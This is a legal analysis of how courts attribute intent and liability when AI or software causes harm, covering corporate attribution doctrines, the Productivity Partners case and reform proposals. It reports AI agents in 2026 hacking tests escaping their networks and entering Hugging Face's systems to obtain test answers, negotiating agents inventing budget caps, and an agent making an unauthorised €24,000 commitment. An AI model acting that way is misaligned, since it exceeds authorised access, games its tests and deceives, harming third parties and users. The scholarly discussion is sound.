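Den Boer and colleagues think competition agencies have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude. Pricing software can respond faster to changes in cost and demand. A broad prohibition might discourage firms from using it, or punish a merchant who did everything that seemed reasonable. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers. When they tried this question, GPT-4's answer was no.

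These are strong reasons not to impose criminal penalties or large damages on firms that had no warning, but weaker reasons to do nothing, because the German study found higher margins at real petrol stations. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities first take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. Unlike the existing data, a census would show whether neighbouring stations rely on the same supplier. Authorities would then know whether to look for a hub or test separate programs.

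## Companies and crimes when no person planned the act

A company can commit fraud, spoof a market or break into a computer. Most of these offences require intent or knowledge, but a company has no mind for a court to examine, so courts have developed several ways of attributing a state of mind to it. The older methods all start from what some person intended or knew, which makes them hard to apply when software carried out the act and nobody planned it.

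### An employee's intent

In the early 1900s, traffic managers at an American railway violated a federal statute by secretly refunding part of the published freight charge to sugar shippers. The railway objected that fining it would punish innocent shareholders. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that a company that benefits from its employees' acts within their authority can also be held responsible for their knowledge and purposes.

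Federal courts have since applied this rule to crimes generally. Even a junior employee's offence can make the company guilty if the employee was doing the company's work and meant at least partly to benefit it. But the rule works by imputing an employee's guilty mind to the company, so it needs an employee who has one. If the head of trading at the futures firm asks for orders that are cancelled before anyone can accept them, the law imputes her purpose to the firm. If she asks only for profit and the program learns to spoof, a court can treat the orders as the firm's but has nobody's purpose to impute to it.

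Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, warned in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they hand decisions over to algorithms, because the law defines corporate misconduct in terms of employee misconduct. His warning is most convincing where employees don't know what the software does. But somebody usually tests or monitors it, and once that person learns what it is doing, the law may attribute their knowledge to the company.

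### The intent of senior people

English law traditionally treats a company as having the state of mind of the few people who direct it, a rule called the identification doctrine. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but one shop had only full-price packets on the shelf because its manager had failed to check. Tesco escaped conviction because its directors had set up a proper system of supervision and the manager was too junior to count as the company. In 2023, Parliament widened this group for economic crimes such as fraud to include senior managers.

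The doctrine favours large companies, whose directors are furthest from the daily work. Software can increase that distance, since a board may approve a system that writes to investors and never see the letters it sends. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong criticises English law for asking whose individual acts or knowledge count as the company's, when much corporate harm comes from procedures and fragmented structures. A senior manager who personally removes a safeguard is easier to hold liable, but must still have had the state of mind the offence requires.

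### Pooled knowledge

On 31 occasions, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount but did not report these. At its trial, the judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, approved this instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A company that divides a task among many people should not be able to plead ignorance because none of them knew everything about it.

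The bank also had to have broken the rule wilfully, which the jury could find from flagrant indifference across the organisation. Adding up what the employees knew was therefore not enough by itself. Other courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge in this way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let jurors combine several employees' innocent pieces of knowledge into a finding that the company knowingly made false claims.

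Suppose an engineer at the futures firm knows that the program cancels nearly all its large orders, and an analyst knows that prices fall whenever one appears. Together they know roughly how the program makes money. A court that accepts pooling employees' knowledge could find that the firm knows this too, even though neither employee has worked it out. But spoofing requires an intent to cancel, and combining what the two employees know does not create that intent if neither of them has it.

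Pooling also covers only what people know, so the program's record of cancelled orders adds nothing if nobody has opened it. Diamantis would change this by sometimes treating companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*. Gervais and Nay cite corporate crime as evidence of how far criminal law already departs from individual minds. The pooled knowledge in *Bank of New England* supports them, although every piece of it came from a person.

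### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposes in *Catching the corporate conscience* that a company's state of mind appears in its systems, policies and practices. She calls this theory systems intentionality and rejects the search for a guilty individual. Bant (2024) explains in *Systems Intentionality* that the system that matters is the one a company actually operates, which may differ from the one in its policy manual.

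Suppose a gym's software keeps charging members who have left unless they cancel through a phone line that nobody answers. The software's author may have assumed that someone would answer the phone, and the manager who cut the phone staff may have known nothing about the charges. A court applying Bant's theory would look at how the parts work together, what they achieve, and what the company must know for the arrangement to make sense. If the gym budgets each year for income from people who have left, and keeps the arrangement after they complain, it is hard to believe the charges are accidental.

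The theory suits automation because a step in a system counts the same whether a clerk or a program performs it. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant extends the theory to public bodies that automate their work, using the example of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients.

### The college that removed its safeguards

The leading judicial discussion of the theory is in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), decided by Australia's highest court, the High Court. Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online diplomas, mostly through recruiters who earned commission. The government paid the fees, and each student who was still enrolled at a "census date", two weeks into each unit of study, owed the government that amount plus 20%.

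Some recruiters misled people or signed up students who could not do the course. To guard against this, College staff telephoned each applicant about 48 hours after the application, when the recruiter was no longer present, and withdrew students who had not logged in and could not be reached. About half of the recruits left or lost their places before the first census date. Recruiters disliked losing commission and began sending people to other colleges.

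On 7 September 2015, the College removed both safeguards. Its monthly revenue rose from $326,125 in August to about $18.9 million in December.

| | Ten months before the change | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Share of enrolments past the first census date with no login | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Fees claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |
| Fees claimed and kept for students who never logged in | $2.0 million | $46.1 million |

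The consumer regulator sued under a statute that prohibits "unconscionable" conduct in trade and expressly covers a "system of conduct". The College replied that it had never intended its recruiters to cheat anyone. It still had a complaints process and had dismissed recruiters for misconduct.

### How far the judges accepted the theory

The High Court dismissed the College's appeal, but the judges differed in how they treated intention. Justice Michelle Gordon adopted Bant's account most fully. She wrote that companies "think" and act through systems, and that a court can infer what a company intended from how its system was designed. Her examples of evidence included staff scripts, pay criteria, audit results and "default settings on automated programs". She inferred that the College meant to produce the result because it had dismantled controls that it knew protected students, and had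 done so to increase profit.

Justice James Edelman separated the company from its staff even further. In his view, a company can act and intend even if no individual did or intended the same thing. Senior people must have authorised the system, and the company then answers for what people or automated processes do as part of it. He also defined intention narrowly, as choosing something as an end or as a means to an end. Foreseeing a consequence, even an inevitable one, is only evidence that someone chose it. A fugitive who boards a plane to Manchester intends to go there, even if he dislikes the city, because the journey is his means of escape.

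In Edelman's view, the College made money by enrolling unsuitable students. About 85% of the fees it kept after the change came from students who never logged in, which supports him.

Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot did not rely on the theory. They held that the College could act unconscionably by increasing a foreseeable risk of misconduct, even without intending any misconduct. They accepted that intending recruiters to cheat is really different from intending to profit while knowing that they cheat. Justice Robert Beech-Jones followed their reasoning on the College's appeal, but he also agreed with Gordon's explanation of how systems reveal intention.

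*Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) says the High Court "endorsed and applied" the theory. That is a fair description of Gordon's reasoning and, in substance, Edelman's, but the court as a whole did not accept a company's system as a general substitute for proof of intent. The case was also civil, under a statute that mentions systems. Two days after the judgment, Bant sent other academics a note, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), in which she claimed only that the two judges' reasoning "arguably" extends to civil and criminal law generally.

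The facts were also easier than in most cases about software that learns. The College's managers chose the change, knew what the safeguards did and had seen what happened without them. An audit of a partner campus that lacked them had found that about 85% of students were passing the census date without ever logging in. If the College had instead told a program to increase revenue, and the program had removed the safeguards, a court would have had much less evidence of what the College intended.

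### When effects differ from design

A system can produce results that nobody designed it for. The blog Astral Codex Ten criticizes the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. A cancer hospital may cure only two-thirds of its patients, but leaving the others uncured is not its purpose. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but the city does not run them for that reason.

The blog does not discuss Bant, whose theory does not treat every effect as intended. Gordon relied on the College's reasons for changing its system and on what it already knew. Gageler and Jagot noted the trial judge's view that the case would have been quite different if the College had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do so. Still, a court that knows a system caused a pattern of harm may mistake poor design for a harmful purpose.

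One way to reduce the danger is to ask whether the company's plan would have worked without the harm. Buses would carry passengers just as well without emissions, but the College's plan depended on enrolling people who would never study. This test fits Edelman's distinction between a chosen means and a foreseen consequence, though companies do not always have plans clear enough to test.

A learned strategy is a harder case, because the program's success may depend on harm that was not part of anything the company chose. The futures firm's program might make money only by placing false orders. But in the program's first weeks, the firm's system consists of a profit target, a limit on losses and some monitoring, none of which requires false orders. If the firm then learns what the program is doing, raises its profit target and switches off the alerts, the false orders become part of the business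 it has chosen to run. The theory is therefore most useful for showing what a company decided to keep, and is little help with a harmful strategy that nobody has noticed yet.

### Using an innocent instrument

Prosecutors can also charge individuals, and people have long been able to commit crimes through someone who did not understand what they were doing. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's young child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder even though she had not planned for the child to give the baby the laudanum.

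Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is treated as having committed it themselves. Despite the name, the innocent person is not a legal agent. The doctrine applies readily to software. If someone tells an AI model to break into a competitor's computers, the break-in is that person's act, even if the model finds a way in that the person could not have imagined. A court may not need the doctrine, because software is a tool.

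But the mother in *Michael* wanted the baby to die. Innocent agency connects a person who already has a guilty mind to an act that someone or something else performed. The *Model Penal Code* also requires the person to have the state of mind specified for the offence. A user who wanted only a high test score and did not expect a break-in has no criminal intent for the doctrine to connect to the break-in.

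### Wilful blindness

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer that the design was a copy.

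Wilful blindness requires suspicion of a particular fact. If an engineer tells the head of trading that the program is almost certainly placing orders it will cancel before they can be filled, and she has the cancellation report deleted without reading it, she is probably wilfully blind. She would not be if she had only read that trained systems sometimes misbehave. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge, but that may not be enough for an offence that requires purpose.

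Australian law is similarly strict about what someone must know to be guilty of assisting an offence. In *Giorgianni v The Queen* (1985), a truck's brakes failed and people died. A jury convicted the driver's employer of procuring dangerous driving after the judge told them it was enough that he *ought* to have known about the brakes. The High Court quashed the conviction. Discussing the case later in *Productivity Partners*, the court explained that someone who assists an offence must know the essential facts or be wilfully blind to them, and that negligence or recklessness is not enough.

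Applying the same rule, the court found Blake Wills, a senior manager at the College's parent company, liable for his part in its conduct. He had discussed the partner campus's audit and chaired the meeting where managers agreed on the plan to drop the safeguards. To be liable, he did not need to know that the law would call the result unconscionable, or how many students would suffer. By analogy, someone who deploys software would need to know what the program does, but not necessarily that it is illegal.

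### Recklessness in deployment

Recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is less knowledge than wilful blindness requires. The relevant act can be the decision to switch a system on, so the prosecution need not show that anyone foresaw the strategy the system later used.

Suppose staff tell a hospital manager that a new program sometimes orders ten times the safe dose of a drug. The manager puts it into service without a dose limit, and a patient dies from an overdose. The manager did not know that this patient would receive an overdose, but knew the program could make that kind of error. A manager who had heard only that AI makes mistakes would be harder to convict. The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends on its size, the benefits of using the program and the available precautions.

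Recklessness is often the most natural accusation against a careless deployer, but it can support a conviction only for offences that don't require a more culpable mental state. It is often enough for manslaughter. Under the main American computer crime statute, it is enough for part of one offence, and that provision became important in the summer of 2026.

### The testing incidents of 2026

To test whether their models can hack, AI companies give them imaginary companies to attack inside a closed network. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test, with some safeguards reduced, had got out of the network and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Thomson Reuters' *When AI agents go rogue* reports that the models had calculated that Hugging Face's database held the answers to the test. Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions taken with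 little or no human direction.

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its models entered real organisations' systems. It had disclosed a fourth by early September. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes Anthropic's cases to human error and notes that the two companies' disclosures were not equally serious.

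Commentators agree that a person who knowingly did the same things would be in serious legal trouble. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* suggests that OpenAI's announcement contains every element of an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) is more cautious, because the software may have pursued its assigned goal by methods that nobody authorised. That caution is justified, because the main offences punish someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the announcement does not identify anyone who did.

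The models are poor candidates because they are not legal persons, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the Ninth Circuit read the statute's "whoever" as referring to people. Anthropic's testers intended a break-in only into a simulated company built for that purpose. They believed no outside computer was involved, so they did not intend to access one without permission. OpenAI's position is weaker because its test environment had one link to the outside, through another company's software. Its staff may have accepted some risk of an escape, but accepting that risk is very different from intending to enter Hugging Face.

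The companies' own liability is hard to establish for the same reason. No employee is known to have wanted the intrusions, so there is no intent to impute under *New York Central*. Pooling employees' knowledge might show that a company knew its model was good at hacking, that its safeguards were off and that its network had a weak point, but this would establish only knowledge of a risk. Bant's theory does not obviously help either, because the tests would have served their purpose if the models had stayed inside the closed network, and the use of a closed network is evidence that the companies wanted them to stay there.

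Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, see more room for liability. They note that no court has ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, and they rely on two older cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student who released a program that copied itself across a network of university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged a customer's car.

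Both cases concern people who set off something they could not fully control, but they have limited value as precedents. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged the damage it would do. Porsche allegedly meant to send its update to the customer's car. Neither case shows that someone intentionally accesses a computer when their program enters it against their wishes.

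Cohen and colleagues also argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless. They rely on section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional. The theory would therefore work best against someone who deliberately sent a model into another company's system and was reckless about the damage. Victims can also sue under the statute, but only over a violation, so they too would have to prove intentional access. A negligence claim would not require that proof, because negligence is an objective standard.

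British law may have a similar gap. Because Britain's main computer crime statute dates from 1990, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of such harm should be an offence. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls the Hugging Face intrusion "a crime in substance but not in law" and proposes a new corporate offence.

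Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments, containment measures and approvals before reducing safeguards. Such a record could defeat a charge of recklessness by showing that the company took reasonable care. But it could also prove that someone recognised the danger, which is one of the two things a prosecutor must prove, so it helps only if the precautions were good. Since July 2026, it has also been harder for companies that run these tests to deny knowing about the danger. A laboratory that now skips checking its network connections would be in a worse legal position than the first laboratories to make that mistake, at least for offences that require only recklessness.

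### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, before the disclosures, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting, under existing criminal laws, people who use AI to illegally break into or damage computers, or to commit another crime during a break-in. It names the statutes on computer crime, wire fraud and fraud involving identity documents. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service lists this as a continuing task for the Justice Department, with no deadline.

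The order creates no new offence and changes no mental element. The access has to be illegal already, so the order's wording fits a criminal who uses a model to steal from a bank's customers much better than it fits a tester whose model escapes. Cohen and colleagues write that companies with reduced safeguards may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order may make prosecution more likely, but a prosecutor who charges unauthorised access still has to prove that someone accessed the computer intentionally.

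## Whether to replace intent with another test

Several legal scholars propose closing liability gaps like the one in the 2026 testing incidents by changing what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. They disagree about whether software has anything like an intention and whose conduct the new test should apply to.

### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin assume that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. Many rules make liability depend on intention, so a company that hands a task to a program may avoid those rules. They think nobody should be able to reduce a legal duty by using a program in place of a person. The people who design, deploy and use the program create the risk, so the law should hold them to an objective standard.

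That standard would usually be reasonable care, even where the law now requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. Where the law already requires more, as it does of an investment adviser, the firm would owe the same high duty when a program gives the advice. In the Law Commission's example of the system that made false statements to investors, the investors would have to show that a careful company would have checked the statements, but no longer that anyone knew they were false.

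Ayres and Balkin point to a similar proposal for American securities law, which two senators introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the need to prove a state of mind and made firms liable for their AI systems' violations unless the firms had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

One objection to replacing intent is that lawmakers required it for a reason. Ayres and Balkin reply that the best reason is human liberty, since a rule that punishes honest mistakes may frighten people out of lawful conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people would otherwise censor themselves. This concern does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

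But a developer or user, rather than the program, might have to pay the damages, and that prospect can frighten them. Defamation law shows how much this fear matters.

### Invented accusations

A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with malice, and they would treat its false accusations like harm caused by a defective product. Developers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its output and keep it up to date. They would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse a poor design.

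A court in Georgia has already considered a claim of this kind. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. He lost without a trial in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the court gave three independent reasons. One was that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. Another was that Walters, whom the court treated as a public figure, had proved neither actual malice nor negligence.

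The ruling on negligence is more useful here. According to the order, which Goldman (2025) quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error however careful it had been, which would be strict liability. An objective standard therefore doesn't guarantee that claimants win, because they still have to identify something the developer should have done differently.

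The change would help public figures most. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a mayor took bribes. Nobody at the developer knew about the statement, so the mayor can hardly prove actual malice, but under the proposed rule the mayor would only need to show that the developer's filter was inadequate. The developer might respond by making the chatbot refuse all questions about politicians' misconduct, even when the misconduct was real.

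Ayres and Balkin answer the concern about readers' interests by saying that the law does not protect a malicious speaker just because people want to listen. That answer addresses deliberate lies, but the actual malice rule also exists so that speakers do not withhold true statements out of excessive caution. A better reply is that reasonable care does not require a developer to suppress every answer that might be wrong.

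Their rule for users is harder to defend. They would generally apply ordinary defamation law to a person who publishes a chatbot's output, but would add a duty to take reasonable steps to verify it. If that duty extended to claims about public figures, a blogger who carelessly repeated a chatbot's false story about a senator could be liable, while one who carelessly repeated a neighbour's gossip would not be. The blogger is a human being with a liberty to speak, which the actual malice rule is meant to protect. Objective standards are much easier to justify for the companies that build and run the software.

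### Copyright and the Supreme Court's preference for intent

Copying a protected work can be infringement whatever the copier intended. Intent affects the damages, which can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful. It also affects whether someone is liable for encouraging others to infringe.

Ayres and Balkin would make reasonable precautions a condition of fair use, the defence AI companies use to justify training on other people's work. For example, a company would have to install filters that block output too close to its training material and respond to copyright owners' requests to remove content. In return, it would not have to defend each output separately.

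On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court required intent in a related area, holding in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that an internet provider is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a claimant can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement.

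Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. She warned that providers would no longer realistically face this kind of liability, regardless of what they knew or whether they took precautions, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports. Her warning supports Ayres and Balkin, since a rule that ignores precautions gives companies little reason to take them.

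Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* predicts that the decision will limit similar claims against generative AI companies. A developer would probably not be liable for contributory infringement if it knew its users were reproducing novels and declined to add a filter. It could still be liable for its own copying, so the proposal on fair use remains open.

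### Treating software conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay would keep the requirement of intent and let the software's behaviour help to satisfy it. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts often infer intent when someone pursues a goal persistently and changes tactics after a setback, and AI systems now behave in these ways. A court may therefore treat their conduct as intentional when that serves the purpose of a particular rule, and hold the people behind the systems responsible.

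They propose that courts weigh five factors:

- autonomy and initiative, meaning how far the system chose its own methods
- persistence towards a goal in spite of obstacles
- inducement of reliance, meaning whether the design predictably led people to trust the system
- opacity, meaning how hard it is to reconstruct why the system acted as it did
- the context of deployment, with a lower threshold in risky areas such as healthcare or services for children

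To test for persistence, Gervais and Nay asked a software agent to build a small web server that would require users to log in. They ran 50 trials and introduced failures in random order and with varying severity: missing software components, file permission errors, conflicts over network ports and corrupted settings. When a command failed, the agent looked for another method and almost never simply repeated the command. It completed the task most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. They think this was because small fixes no longer worked, so the agent had to start again with a new approach, sometimes in a different programming language.

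It did not substitute a different goal in any of the 50 trials. When it gave up, it explained what had stopped it, and in several of these trials it had already written complete code that the damaged environment could not run.

The second experiment was the software licence negotiation, in which the two systems regularly invented budget ceilings. The buyer's system also had instructions to obtain flexible terms and source code access, and the seller's to protect intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the contracts included terms that appeared in neither side's instructions.

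### What persistence proves, and about whom

The software agent changed its goal in none of the 50 trials, but even if the trials were independent, a true rate of almost 6% would produce that result about one time in 20. The agent had only one task and no reason to prefer another. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so it would be worth having people check what it counted as a change of goal.

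A more basic difficulty is that persistence proves intent in a human trial mainly by ruling out accident. A burglar who tries the door, then a window, then the skylight did not enter by accident. The jury already knows that burglars have purposes and uses the evidence to work out which one he had. A car's navigation system also finds a new route after every missed turn, but nobody treats this as evidence of intent.

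Even if a court accepts that the software agent intended to build the server, the instruction is far more direct proof that the user wanted it built. Legal disputes usually concern something the user did not ask for. If the software agent had deleted another customer's files to make room, its persistence would suggest that the deletion was a means to an end and not a random fault. But that persistence would not show that the user wanted the deletion or knew about it, and no existing rule imputes a program's aims to its user.

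The experiment is better evidence of what deployers can expect. Gervais and Nay use it this way in their argument about recklessness and reject the idea of a guilty machine.

The invented budget ceilings are closer to the conduct that courts have to judge. Suppose a buyer's program tells a seller that head office has capped spending at $50,000, when there is no cap. Treating the statement as an intentional lie could give the seller a claim for fraud against a buyer who knew nothing about it. That seems fair if the seller only wants to undo the contract, which courts may allow even for an innocent misstatement, but punitive damages would be much harder to justify.

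Gervais and Nay can accommodate this difference, because in their scheme the same conduct may count as intentional for one rule and not for another. This is also their answer, and a convincing one, to critics who say they are making software a legal person under another name. A finding of intent in one field would not carry over to others, the program would gain no rights, and liability would stay with people and companies.

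Two of Gervais and Nay's five factors, opacity and context, have nothing to do with aims. An opaque hospital program that orders the wrong dose because of a rounding error would score highly on both, but few people would call the dose intentional. Gervais and Nay reply that the factors only justify treating conduct as intentional and do not establish intent as a fact. Their approach then becomes hard to distinguish from an objective standard, except that the label "intentional" can bring heavier damages and fewer defences. A company deserves to know in advance whether it faces those consequences, and it cannot predict this from five unweighted factors.

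Gervais and Nay's main legal example has the same weakness. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots, died by suicide. A federal court in Florida allowed the case to proceed because the company's design choices might have created an unreasonable and foreseeable risk. Gervais and Nay suggest that when a company designs a system to hold users' attention, the law may treat the resulting influence as intentional. But the claims were for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, so the court didn't need to treat the influence as intentional, and the case supports objective standards at least as well as intent-based ones.

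### Software that must obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would impose duties on the software itself. It focuses mainly on future agents that can do anything a skilled person can do at a computer, including fraud and extortion. Suing the people behind such agents will not always prevent harm, particularly in government, where officials often have immunity. But software that can read and reason about the law can also refuse an illegal instruction, much as a human employee can. The paper concludes that, at least where the stakes are high, the law should require people who design software agents to make them obey it.

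One proposal would give software agents legal duties of their own. It compares such an agent to a knife that could sense a murder coming and retract its blade, which it would be reasonable to require the knife to do. The proposal calls a system with such duties a "legal actor", which could have duties without having any rights. Critics fear that this would excuse the humans, but under the proposal developers and users would have their own duty to make sure the system complied.

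Most legal duties refer to a mental state, so courts would need to know what counts as a breach by a system with no recognised mental state. O'Keefe and colleagues think some mental states could be understood as functional properties, such as a disposition to pursue a particular end. A court could also infer a mental state from outward facts, for example by presuming that a system knows whatever information it received for the task.

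That presumption could give the wrong result when a model has been told something false. Anthropic's testers told their models that they were in a simulation, so the models would count as "knowing" this even when they entered real organisations' systems. A court would need another rule for cases where the models also saw signs that the systems were real.

Alternatively, the law could ignore mental states and define a breach by the act alone. One offence in the *Model Penal Code* covers people who make false or misleading written statements to obtain property. Under this approach, a software agent would comply if it never made such a statement, regardless of what it "knew". O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

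The act-only test works for false statements because honest businesses don't need to make them. It works badly for spoofing because cancelling an order is a crime only when done with a certain intent. To comply with an act-only ban, a trading program could never cancel an order, and no market maker could use such a program.

O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts consider all the evidence together rather than insist on one test. They could add that nobody goes to prison because a design rule is too strict. But a useful rule for trading software would have to distinguish between reasons for cancelling an order, so it would need some account of the software's own aims. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions that might supply one.

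### Borrowing from joint action

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares what a program did with what its user had planned, without asking about the program's mental state. American tort law already holds people liable for harm they cause together under a common design, or for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. Yao combines these rules with the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of joint action, in which people act jointly when their plans fit together and each responds to the other. Yao accepts that software cannot truly share a plan, but the theory can help a court find the point where a program departed from what its user had agreed to.

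In one of Yao's examples, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked a software agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal but not the method. The company that let the software make large commitments without asking him might then be liable. If a program abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao would treat it as on a frolic, which would free the user from liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

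Developers would meet their duty of care by building software that asks for confirmation before high-risk actions, discloses uncertainty, checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal and keeps records. Courts could apply much of this standard easily, since it is usually clear whether a program asked for confirmation.

The contractor analogy is less persuasive because it would reward users for giving vague instructions, since a user who specifies less also controls less. Gervais and Nay use agency law to argue the opposite, that a principal who delegates more discretion takes on more risk. DeMott's rejection of the frolic defence for malfunctioning software also counts against Yao.

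In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) doubt that courts can always separate the human's contribution from the machine's. Where the two can't be separated, they would replace the search for a cause with strict liability for businesses or no-fault compensation schemes. Neither approach would help a court decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

### California's AB 316

California has enacted a much narrower rule. AB 316, which EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* lists as effective from January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

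The rule was a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this argument, though it cited Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) raised the concern that unpredictable systems could strain liability rules that depend on foreseeability and blame.

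Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved under California's AB 316. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defences and evidence it left available. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

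AB 316 therefore removes one defence, but the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. In a deceit case, the claimant must prove the defendant's state of mind. If the company in the Law Commission's example were in California, it could not argue that its correspondence system had acted alone. It could still show that no employee knew the statements were false or was reckless about their truth, because the investor has to prove that knowledge or recklessness. The investor might do better to sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did.

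This distinction is harder to draw in negligence cases. A company may not argue that the AI acted alone, but it may argue that no careful company could have foreseen what the AI would do, and a jury might hear much the same evidence for both arguments. The permitted argument fails if the danger was foreseeable, however autonomous the system was. The section has no effect on criminal cases.

### Making the software a legal person

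In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Shruti Rajagopalan objects that this would be hard to enforce. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. Personhood alone, she says, would give software "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*).

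A legislature could require every such program to have a human representative and insurance without making the program a person. Rajagopalan proposes a similar scheme, with registration, proof of financial responsibility and a power to suspend the program. Some legislators want to rule out personhood in advance. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* cites an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems any form of personhood.

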